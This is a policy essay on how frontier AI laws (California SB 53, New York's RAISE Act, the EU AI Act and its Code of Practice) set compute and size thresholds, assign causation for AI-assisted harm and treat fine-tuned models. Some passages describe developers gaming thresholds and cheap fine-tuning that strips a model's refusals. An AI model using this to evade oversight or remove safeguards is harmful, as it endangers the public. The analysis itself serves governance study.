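The two main state laws on frontier AI set tiers by computing power and developer size, regardless of how a model is used. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a report when releasing a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

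New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Amendments replaced this test with California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

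In both states, revenue matters only once a developer has crossed the computing threshold. A company with revenue of $50 billion and no model above 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier developer. The legislatures may have thought such a company unlikely when they chose the threshold.

### Cost, predictability and attention

Supporters argue that tiers keep the cost of regulation in proportion to the danger. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, testers and a written framework however many customers it has. If these cost $2 million a year, they take 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. A revenue threshold spares companies that can less easily afford compliance, but it doesn't measure what their models can do. A small laboratory that publishes the weights of a dangerous model may cause more harm than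 a large one that monitors its customers. California's rule sensibly requires even small developers of frontier models to publish a report.

Predictability is a stronger argument for a computing threshold. Developers can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it starts, but they learn what the model can do only during training or afterwards, sometimes months after release. Such a threshold therefore lets investors and engineers plan for the legal duties. However, lawmakers can also change the duties. The EU's postponement entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary. Those that had waited for a delay were better off, and they may well wait again before the new deadlines.

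Tiers also help an agency with few experts concentrate on the systems that matter most. How well this works depends on where the line is and what is required of models above it. Suppose, hypothetically, that testing a model costs $1 million. A line at 10²⁶ operations covers four models, of which three are dangerous. A line at 10²⁵ covers 30, of which eight are dangerous. Testing under the lower line costs $26 million more and finds five more dangerous models, at $5.2 million each. That is worth paying if one of them could contribute to a catastrophe. But if every model above the line had to wait a year before release, the lower line would delay 22 harmless models instead of one, and could easily stop being worthwhile. This is a reason to make the first tier broad but require little beyond testing and reporting, and to keep stricter requirements for models that do badly in the tests.

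### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train and so fall below the threshold in the state laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories use a measure from the first stage of training to agree on limits. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that its figure already includes the later stages of training, so counting these would not bring the models over the threshold.

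A hypothetical Claude model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations would be treated differently under SB 53 and EU law. Under SB 53 it is not a frontier model, so Anthropic does not have to publish a report when it releases the model, and an accident with it is not a critical safety incident, however serious. If Anthropic has trained another model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it is still a large frontier developer and must keep its framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. If it has no such model, it has none of these duties. In the EU, the 4 × 10²⁵ model is above the threshold for systemic risk, so Anthropic has the full set of duties that come with that classification.

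Anthropic probably does have models above 10²⁶ operations, since Kaplan wrote "most" and not "all". Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, guessed that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, used more. Nesov also guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that better training methods have since cut the computing needed for the same result by a factor of three. If both guesses are right, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10²⁶ operations. Both laws require *more than* 10²⁶, so they would cover Fable but exempt the new model. These numbers are rough guesses, but as long as training methods improve, developers can build ever more capable models that stay below a fixed threshold.

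Part of the reason is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well on the measure from the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 on the first-stage measure but scored lower on the index, 137 against 149. The comparison between companies is rough because they train on different data and Anthropic's tests used different settings. The Sonnet comparison is more convincing because all three models come from one company.

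Two earlier signs came before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had written about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that the model was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's note in March. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that each GPT model before GPT-5 took roughly a hundred times as much computing as its predecessor. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations for the first stage of training alone, but OpenAI did not follow it.

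Kaplan's disclosure does not prove that the exempt models are dangerous, since a model can be the best in the world at mathematics and pose little threat to anyone. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave one example of a gap that mattered. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports him saying that relying on the 10²⁶ line alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient, so its figures call for some caution, but the conclusion it drew from them would bring more of its own models under regulation.

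Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that a developer must also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November that a 10²⁵ limit would burden small developers and help rich ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the argument that this limit is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations of leading models.

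Sacks's objection would work against a rule with no size condition, but it is weak against Anthropic's version, which exempts small developers. Kaplan's figures also weaken the comparison, since many Claude models exceed the proposed line by less than a factor of ten, if at all. A more serious problem is that the lower threshold will go out of date in the same way as the old one. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then in a little over two years a developer will need fewer than 10²⁵ operations to get a result that takes 10²⁶ today.

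### Staying just below the line

Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay slightly below it. Suppose the duties above 10²⁶ operations cost $5 million a year, and a developer is planning a run of 1.02 × 10²⁶. Cutting the run by 2% saves the developer $5 million a year, and users could hardly tell the resulting model from the one it had planned. The public faces nearly the same danger, but the regulator learns nothing about it. Duties that increased smoothly with the amount of computing would be harder to avoid this way, but the rule would be harder to write because some duties, such as publishing a report, can't be increased gradually.

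A developer can also change how it counts computing. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan list several ambiguities, such as whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restart from an earlier point. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations on training and 3 × 10²⁴ on generating data for it, the model is above the EU's threshold when both count (1.1 × 10²⁵) but below it when only training counts. According to the preamble to the EU Act, generating such data counts. SB 53 doesn't mention it, so two jurisdictions with the same numerical threshold could classify the same model differently.

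If a regulated model discovers a better design for AI systems, and its developer uses that design to train a new model with little computing power, the new model is exempt even though its abilities come partly from the regulated one. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the same duties should apply to the new model, and how to decide this when human researchers also contributed. Regulators could investigate developers' records to prevent evasion, but their few experts would then be occupied with counting computing operations, which are a poor measure of danger.

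Companies can evade tiers based on use in a different way. Under the EU Act, a system's class depends on its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and advertising. A company could describe software for ranking job applicants as a general tool for sorting documents. The Act partly addresses this by transferring the provider's duties to a customer who puts such a tool to a high-risk use. This keeps the system covered by the law, but the duties may fall on a small employer that knows very little about how the software works.

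### Regulating large developers instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating companies instead of models. The law would cover a company that, for example, spent more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. American law treats banks and insurers similarly because they introduce risky new products faster than a legislature can define them. The rules would apply to the company's activities as a whole, including how it protects secret training methods and guards its safety systems against sabotage by employees.

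Their evidence against regulating models came from SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That month, OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers by "thinking" for longer before replying. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Computing used to answer questions doesn't count as training, so a developer can make a system more capable without bringing it closer to the threshold. Kaplan's disclosure two years later shows that o1-mini was not the only such case.

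Spending figures show how much the choice of trigger matters. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Any plausible spending threshold would cover Anthropic, however few operations it used to train each model. The table compares two hypothetical developers, each with just one model, trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. One has $10 billion in AI revenue and $5 billion in annual research spending. The other is a start-up with $20 million in revenue and only slightly higher spending.

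| Rule | Large company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Covered | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | Exempt | Exempt |
| New York's RAISE Act | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Covered | Exempt |
| Spending threshold, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest | Covered | Exempt |

The state laws do worst here because they exempt even the large company. Their drafters could fix this by covering any sufficiently large developer, even one without a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested size thresholds, such as around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

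A rule for companies also lets a regulator assess how much risk a whole company adds. Suppose a developer sells two nearly identical models. Withdrawing either one would save only two lives a year, because attackers would switch to the other, but withdrawing both would save 20. A regulator who assessed the models one at a time would record two small increments and miss most of the deaths the company could prevent. Assessing the company as a whole would include the harm that attackers could do with either of its models, but would still leave out the harm they could also do with other companies' models.

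The weakness of the approach, listed in the table's last column, is that it can miss small developers. Frontier models have so far come from a few very large companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten such firms in the United States. But each improvement in efficiency lets smaller developers reach abilities that used to require billions of dollars. A spending threshold would miss a small laboratory that produced a dangerous model cheaply, and the EU's computing threshold might miss it too. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want entity-based rules to replace all others, and this case is the best reason to keep a rule that applies to dangerous models whoever makes them.

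Such a rule could refer directly to dangerous abilities instead of using a proxy. Kaplan favours something like this for pacing AI development, with tests of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is too early to write dangerous properties into a legal trigger, because researchers disagree about which ones matter and how to measure them. They also note that such properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Their objection applies to a law that imposes no duties until a test finds danger, but it is much weaker if large developers already have to test and the results only determine whether they must do more.

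### American release controls in 2026

In 2026, the US government instead dealt with frontier models one at a time. Executive Order 14409 came after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework for access to models before release. The order ruled out any mandatory licence. Just Security, a legal website, argued that the president could not have imposed one without authority from Congress.

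Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models until July 1. On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI's cooperation may have been formally voluntary, but the company had just seen Anthropic switch off its models because of the export controls. The administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 by July 8. Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the later analysis in Lawfare, concludes that these steps together amount to a licensing system in practice, though none does so alone.

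Case-by-case control has advantages over tiers. Officials could act against Mythos because of what they thought it could do, regardless of how many operations its training took, and a developer cannot escape such a decision by cutting 2% from a training run. Both restrictions were also short. Anthropic's models were unavailable for less than three weeks, and OpenAI's wider launch was delayed by less than two. The EU, by contrast, needed new legislation to change its dates.

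A developer can't plan for a rule it has never seen. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action "entirely arbitrary", because the government had no formal tests and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. A report from Amazon about a jailbreak apparently triggered the action. It is unclear whether officials asked what an attacker could already do with other models. They may have acted on the danger the model posed on its own, on the danger it added, or on neither. Their basis for acting would affect whether the next developer with a similar model should expect the same treatment.

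Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticises the administration, warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which he had invested. The example is hypothetical, and the article concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter, and without published criteria the company had no good way to show whether officials were treating it differently from its rivals. Published tiers, even badly designed ones, would give a developer a text to cite when arguing that it had been put in the wrong tier.

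The article recommends that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers a narrower version, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. This would limit arbitrary decisions, and it could work with tiers, which would supply the test results that officials need before they act. But requiring the risk to be imminent sets a high bar. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, the harm may be a year away, but the last chance to prevent it is before publication.

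## What the law counts as contributing to harm

A law that holds developers responsible for the risk they add needs a test for deciding when a product has contributed enough to a harm to count against its maker. Courts have developed several such tests in tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from those who wronged them. Recent AI statutes borrow some of the wording.

The usual test is but-for causation, under which a defendant caused a harm if, and only if, it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Incremental risk, R(S with i) − R(S), is the same comparison made before any harm occurs, using probabilities instead of proof.

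The but-for test fails when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a 1920 Minnesota case, the plaintiff blamed a railway's fire that had merged with another fire before burning the property. If either fire alone would have destroyed it, the railway could argue that its fire made no difference, whoever started the other could argue the same, and the owner would recover nothing. The Minnesota Supreme Court avoided this result by accepting that the railway was liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage. The 26 shared deaths in the running example raise the same problem, because attackers could cause them with either the old models or the new one.

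### Two models and one attacker

Suppose an attacker releases a chemical weapon that seriously injures 120 people and causes $120 million in losses. The attacker needed expert help to succeed and consulted two AI models from different companies, A and B, either of which could provide it. The attack had a 45% chance of success with one model and a 50% chance with both. The attacker deleted the conversations, so nobody can tell whose answer made the weapon work. Suppose also that both companies were negligent in releasing models with weak safeguards, since a company that did nothing wrong would usually owe nothing.

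Under the but-for test, the victims lose against both companies. They can't prove which answer the attacker used, and even if they could, the attack would have been almost as likely to succeed with the other model alone.

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, after several employers negligently exposed them to asbestos. Medical science could not show whose dust was responsible. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the claims because each employer had materially increased the risk. A material increase can be quite small. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court upheld full liability for an employer whose dust had raised a worker's risk by 18% above the risk from asbestos in the general environment.

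A court that applied this test to the two models would have to choose a baseline. Without B in the baseline, A raised the attacker's chance from zero to 45%, but with B included, A raised it only from 45% to 50%. The same is true of B. *Fairchild* gives little guidance, because each employer's dust added to the danger whatever the others did. A judge who counted only the five-point increase might decide that neither company had materially increased the risk, and the victims would again recover nothing. It would be better to measure each model on its own, as the Minnesota court in effect did with the fires.

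English judges have also kept the exception narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost its sight after doctors gave it too much oxygen, but four other conditions could have caused the blindness. The Lords refused to presume that the oxygen was the cause, and later cases limit the exception to sources that do harm in the same way. Two chatbots would probably meet that condition, but a chatbot and a human accomplice might not.

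*Barker v Corus* (2006) decided how much each defendant had to pay. Vernon Barker had worked with asbestos for two employers, one of them insolvent by the time of the case, and also while self-employed. The Lords held that an employer owed damages only in proportion to the risk it had contributed. Under that rule, because A and B contributed equally, each company would owe $60 million, and if B's developer were bankrupt, the victims would lose half their compensation. Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma within three months, so a victim can again claim the full amount from any responsible employer, which may then recover part of it from the others.

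*Barker* resembles incremental regulation because each defendant pays only for the risk it contributed. But the shares in *Barker* add up to the whole risk. The two models' increments of five points each add up to only ten of the 50, so a law based on them would hold nobody responsible for the other 40.

California's Supreme Court divided liability differently in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage that caused cancer in some of the daughters exposed to it before birth. About 200 companies had sold DES, and Sindell could not identify which one made her mother's pills. The court held that each manufacturer she sued would owe damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. If A had 60% of the market and B had 20%, their developers would owe $72 million and $24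 million. The court confirmed in a later case that each manufacturer owes only its own share, so the victims would bear the remaining $24 million.

Market-share liability worked for DES because the pills were chemically identical. It suits AI models less well, since a popular model with strong safeguards may contribute less to attacks than an obscure one without them. New York's highest court likewise rejected the method for handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), because a manufacturer's sales did not measure how much danger its conduct had created.

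| Test | Outcome in the invented case |
|---|---|
| But-for causation | Neither company pays |
| Material increase in risk, with full liability | Victims can claim the whole $120 million from either company, if the court measures each model alone |
| Share of the risk (*Barker*) | $60 million each |
| Share of the market (*Sindell*) | $72 million and $24 million, with $24 million uncompensated |

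A regulator can act before anyone is harmed. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a group of states challenged the US Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that American cars contributed too little to climate change for the states to sue over its refusal, especially as emissions from China and India were growing. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, reasoning that American transport produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide and that a cut would slow the global increase whatever happened elsewhere. The majority added that agencies do not usually solve large problems "in one fell regulatory swoop". It held that the Clean Air Act, which covers emissions that "cause, or contribute to" dangerous pollution, gave the agency power to regulate these gases, and that the agency could decline to act only for reasons based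 on the statute.

With a similar statute, an AI regulator could start with A even though B was still on sale. However, the analogy with carbon dioxide is limited, because each tonne adds to the warming and a partial cut helps at once, while blocking A lowers the attacker's chance of success only from 50% to 45%. Most of the benefit comes from regulating B as well. *Massachusetts v. EPA* is therefore a good answer to the claim that a small contribution puts a developer beyond regulation, but it doesn't show that a rule for one developer would be effective.

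### From "materially enabled" to "materially contribute"

The AI statutes avoid a strict but-for test. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill known as SB 1047, would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm "caused or materially enabled" by the model. Since enabling was enough, A's developer could not have escaped liability merely by showing that B would have enabled the same attack.

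New York's RAISE Act went through three versions with different tests. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced that March, also used "caused or materially enabled", but added a condition for harm that a human being inflicts with a model's help. The developer's activities must have made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to do so. This is close to the *Fairchild* test and has the same gap, because the text did not specify a baseline. With B already available, A made the attack only slightly more likely.

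The version that the New York State Senate and Assembly passed in June 2025 made this a stricter, three-part condition. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, the attacker's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the harm had to be one that better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated. The "substantial factor" wording resembles that in the Minnesota fire case and would have worked well for the two models. But the last part reintroduces but-for causation. A's developer could argue that none of its safeguards would have prevented the attack, because the attacker had B. The best reply would be that "mitigated" covers even a reduction from 50% to 45%, but a judge might find that too small.

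On March 27, 2026, Governor Hochul signed an amendment that replaced most of the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Assembly's *A. 9449*, takes its definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53. Both laws define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

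Neither law defines "materially contribute". On its ordinary meaning, the phrase covers both A and B, because each gave enough help for the attack. It is the best of the four formulas for overlapping risks, because it does not compare the outcome with a world where the rival remains or require that the developer could have prevented the harm alone. However, the list of incidents leaves out the case where a person asks a model for cyberattack code and then carries out the attack, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. SB 1047, by contrast, expressly covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

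The amended New York law also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. This clause mattered more in the June version, which also banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. The amended law drops that ban. Its remaining penalties are for failing to publish or report, making false statements or breaking the company's own framework, so a developer that files no report cannot excuse itself by blaming a rival's model for an attack. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

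### Does information count if it is already public?

All of these laws except the first two versions of the RAISE Act exclude some information that people can find elsewhere. Each exclusion sets a baseline, because lawmakers have to decide which other sources to treat as already available.

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably find in public, as long as the source was not a "covered model" or a derivative of one. The words "ordinary person" narrowed the exclusion. *my takes on sb 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that many people thought the bill ignored all public information, when it would still have counted public information that an ordinary person could not have obtained. The term "covered model" widened the exclusion because it meant only models above the bill's thresholds for computing power and cost, so answers from any smaller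 AI model counted as a public source.

SB 53 reverses both choices. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the law, excludes information that the public can already get elsewhere in a "substantially similar form", provided the other source is not a foundation model. It doesn't mention an ordinary person. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, and sets no minimum amount of computing. The table shows whether a model's dangerous answer still counts as a risk if the same information is available from another source.

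| Other source of the information | SB 1047 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| A rival model above SB 1047's thresholds | Counts | Counts |
| A smaller general-purpose model that anyone can use | Does not count | Counts |
| A public archive that only specialists know how to search | Counts | Does not count, if the form is similar |
| A web page that anyone can easily find | Does not count | Does not count |

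The difference in the second row matters because very capable models can fall below a computing threshold. Under SB 1047's original threshold, any answer an ordinary person could get from such a model would have counted as public information, so developers of larger models could have left the same answer out of their risk assessments, a problem SB 53 avoids.

So SB 53 writes a pre-AI baseline into law, with some qualifications. The baseline covers only information, so when a model acts by itself, for example by running a cyberattack, the exclusion is irrelevant and a developer has to rely on the general words "materially contribute". Specialised AI counts as an ordinary source if it is not a foundation model, so a narrow program for designing molecules might belong to the baseline. The baseline also has no fixed date, so it can change. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public website,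 a developer could argue that the website is now a source other than a foundation model. The text doesn't settle whether the origin of the words matters, and this question will become more important as AI writes more of the web.

The documents from the bill's passage do not show how deliberate the choice was. A California Legislature analysis lists the exclusion among the late amendments but describes it as covering anything similar to "a publicly available source", without mentioning foundation models. An analysis for the California State Assembly in September 2025 gives the full wording. A court would start from the words of the law, which are clear on this point. The same exclusion has also appeared in New York and in a bill that the Illinois General Assembly has considered.

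Suppose that ten journal articles each contain one step of a dangerous procedure and a model combines them into a single correct plan. Every step is public, but the plan is not public in a "substantially similar form", so the developer should probably still count it. This is sensible because much of a model's uplift comes from selecting and organising what others have published.

For now, these definitions mostly determine what developers must assess and disclose. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy while letting companies design their own risk management. A large developer must count the danger from A even if B is equally dangerous, but SB 53 does not forbid it from publishing a framework that lets it relax its safeguards because of B. California uses a pre-AI baseline for describing risk but lets companies choose the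 baseline for deciding how to respond.

### Comparisons under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice offers developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The Code treats safety measures, such as refusals, differently from security against theft of model weights.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires less safety work from a developer if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer must also know the reference model well. Its own models meet this condition automatically, but a rival's model meets it only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable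 grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then not create a materially different scenario for the harm in question. It must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and it must have no other known difference that would materially raise it. A developer that shows all this must still assess its model, but it doesn't have to have independent evaluators test the model for that risk, and it doesn't have to give outside researchers free access after release. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

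This is a much better use of comparison than the competitor clauses in company policies, because the reference model has to be acceptable in its own right. The developer of A could not cite B, because B is dangerous and the developer has never seen its weights. The weak point is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code, provided that the developer knows of no reason to distrust it.

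For security, the Code does allow comparison with a dangerous model. A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model, even if the open-weight model is unsafe. A model that only equals the best open-weight model must still have full protection.

The commitment on safety measures has no such exemption, but Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether developers may still compare themselves with competitors there. The text mostly suggests that they may not. Developers must show that the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and their risk tiers must refer to the model's own capabilities. The drafters also included an exemption in the security commitment but not in the safety one, which suggests that they did not intend it for both. However, developers may study rival models' capabilities when gathering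 information about a risk, and a developer could argue that only the added risk "stems" from its model. The Commission could resolve the question with brief guidance.

### When someone else modifies the model

A company may fine-tune another developer's general-purpose model and release the result. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, that company generally becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff is 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of the Act's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

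The obvious objection is that small modifications can add large risks. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute of the original training. In this example, that would be under 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a thirtieth of the threshold. That can be enough to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes research showing that even fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can weaken the safeguards, so a company may raise the risk without knowing it.

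In the running example, suppose the new model is the only AI system and its safeguards stop three-quarters of the attacks, so 7 people die each year instead of 28. If a stranger spends a few hundred dollars to remove the safeguards, 21 more people die each year. The law gives the stranger none of a provider's duties, but it gives all of them to a company that uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to make the same model better at poetry.

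The number of people modifying models helps explain the Commission's choice. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung report that the platform Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and that Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. A regulator could not supervise everyone who modifies a model, and most of them do nothing dangerous. There were also surprisingly few verified cases of serious harm from a modified model, although it is often hard to prove that a modification was responsible.

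American lawmakers set different thresholds. SB 1047 treated a company as the developer of a new model if it fine-tuned a covered one with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. SB 53 is the most lenient, because a company that cheaply alters someone else's frontier model does not count as a frontier developer. All of these rules share the EU's weakness, because they measure the effort that goes into a modification rather than its effect.

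Williams, Schuett and Anderljung would regulate a modifier only if it has probably raised the risk to an unacceptable level and imposing duties on the modifier would meaningfully reduce that risk. They suggest combining a specific criterion, such as computing power, with a general one, such as whether the modifier had reason to believe that its changes were dangerous. The general criterion would cover a company that knowingly sells a version of a model with its refusals removed, however little the change cost. It would not stop a criminal who modifies a model in secret, so they expect lawmakers will also have to require the original developers to guard against dangerous modifications.

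The Code of Practice already does part of this. It requires developers to use safety measures that can withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, and to take into account how they will release the model. A company that offers fine-tuning only through its own service can inspect the training data and refuse a customer. A company that plans to publish the weights should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and assess the model in the example at 28 deaths a year, not 7.

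## How small permitted increases add up

The accumulation objection is that limiting the risk added by each release does not limit the total risk to the public from all releases together. In the running example, the law allows any model that adds no more than five deaths a year. If the toll starts at 130 deaths a year and twenty developers each release a model that adds five, it would reach 230 without anyone breaking the law.

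### What a cap guarantees

Write R₀ for the total risk before the first release, and d₁, d₂ and so on for what each release adds to the world as it stands at that moment. After n releases the total is

Rₙ = R₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

If the law caps each increment at c, it guarantees only that the total risk after n releases, Rₙ, is no higher than R₀ + n × c. That bound rises with every release, and the law does not limit n. Many releases add less than the cap, and some reduce the risk, such as a safer model that replaces a worse one. The actual total may therefore stay well below the bound, but the cap does nothing to bring this about.

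A percentage cap is worse because it permits larger increases as the total risk grows. If twenty releases each raise total risk by 5%, they multiply it by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, and the toll rises from 130 deaths to 345. The first release adds 6.5 deaths and the twentieth about 16, although both are 5% increases.

The sum above is exact only if the baseline for each release includes all the earlier ones. The model alone adds 2 deaths and the laboratory tool alone adds 5, but together they add 50. If both developers apply in the same week and the regulator measures each product against a world without the other, it will record increments of 2 and 5 and allow both, and the toll will rise from 130 to 180. If the regulator instead assessed the products one after the other, with the first included in the baseline for the second, it would find that the second adds at least 45 and refuse it. Frontier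 models now appear so often that overlapping applications would be common.

### Ten chances of the same disaster

Expected deaths from separate accidents add up, but the total probability of a catastrophe depends on how correlated the developers' risks are. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a worldwide disaster. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If they are fully correlated, so that either all ten developers fail or none does, the probability is 1%. The risks could be fully correlated if all ten used the same training method and the only uncertainty was whether that method is safe.

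The actual risk is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared method has a flaw, and that if it does, each of the ten developers independently has a 10% chance of disaster. Each developer's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance of at least one disaster among the ten is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5%.

| How the chances are related | Combined chance | Added by the tenth developer |
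|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | 0.91 points |
| Partly shared | 6.5% | 0.39 points |
| Fully correlated | 1% | 0 |

All ten developers could honestly report the same 1% risk in every row, so a regulator who reads their reports one by one can't tell which row applies. Correlation lowers the combined chance of disaster, but it also makes that chance harder to reduce. In the bottom row, the chance would still be 1% even if nine of the ten developers closed down.

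### Two models that do the same thing

The same problem arises with misuse when two models are perfect substitutes. Suppose a type of attack kills 100 people a year without AI, and 126 if attackers have model A, model B or both. Withdrawing only A changes nothing, because R(A and B) − R(B) = 126 − 126 = 0, and the same is true of withdrawing only B. Each model therefore has an increment of zero, even though together they add 26 deaths a year.

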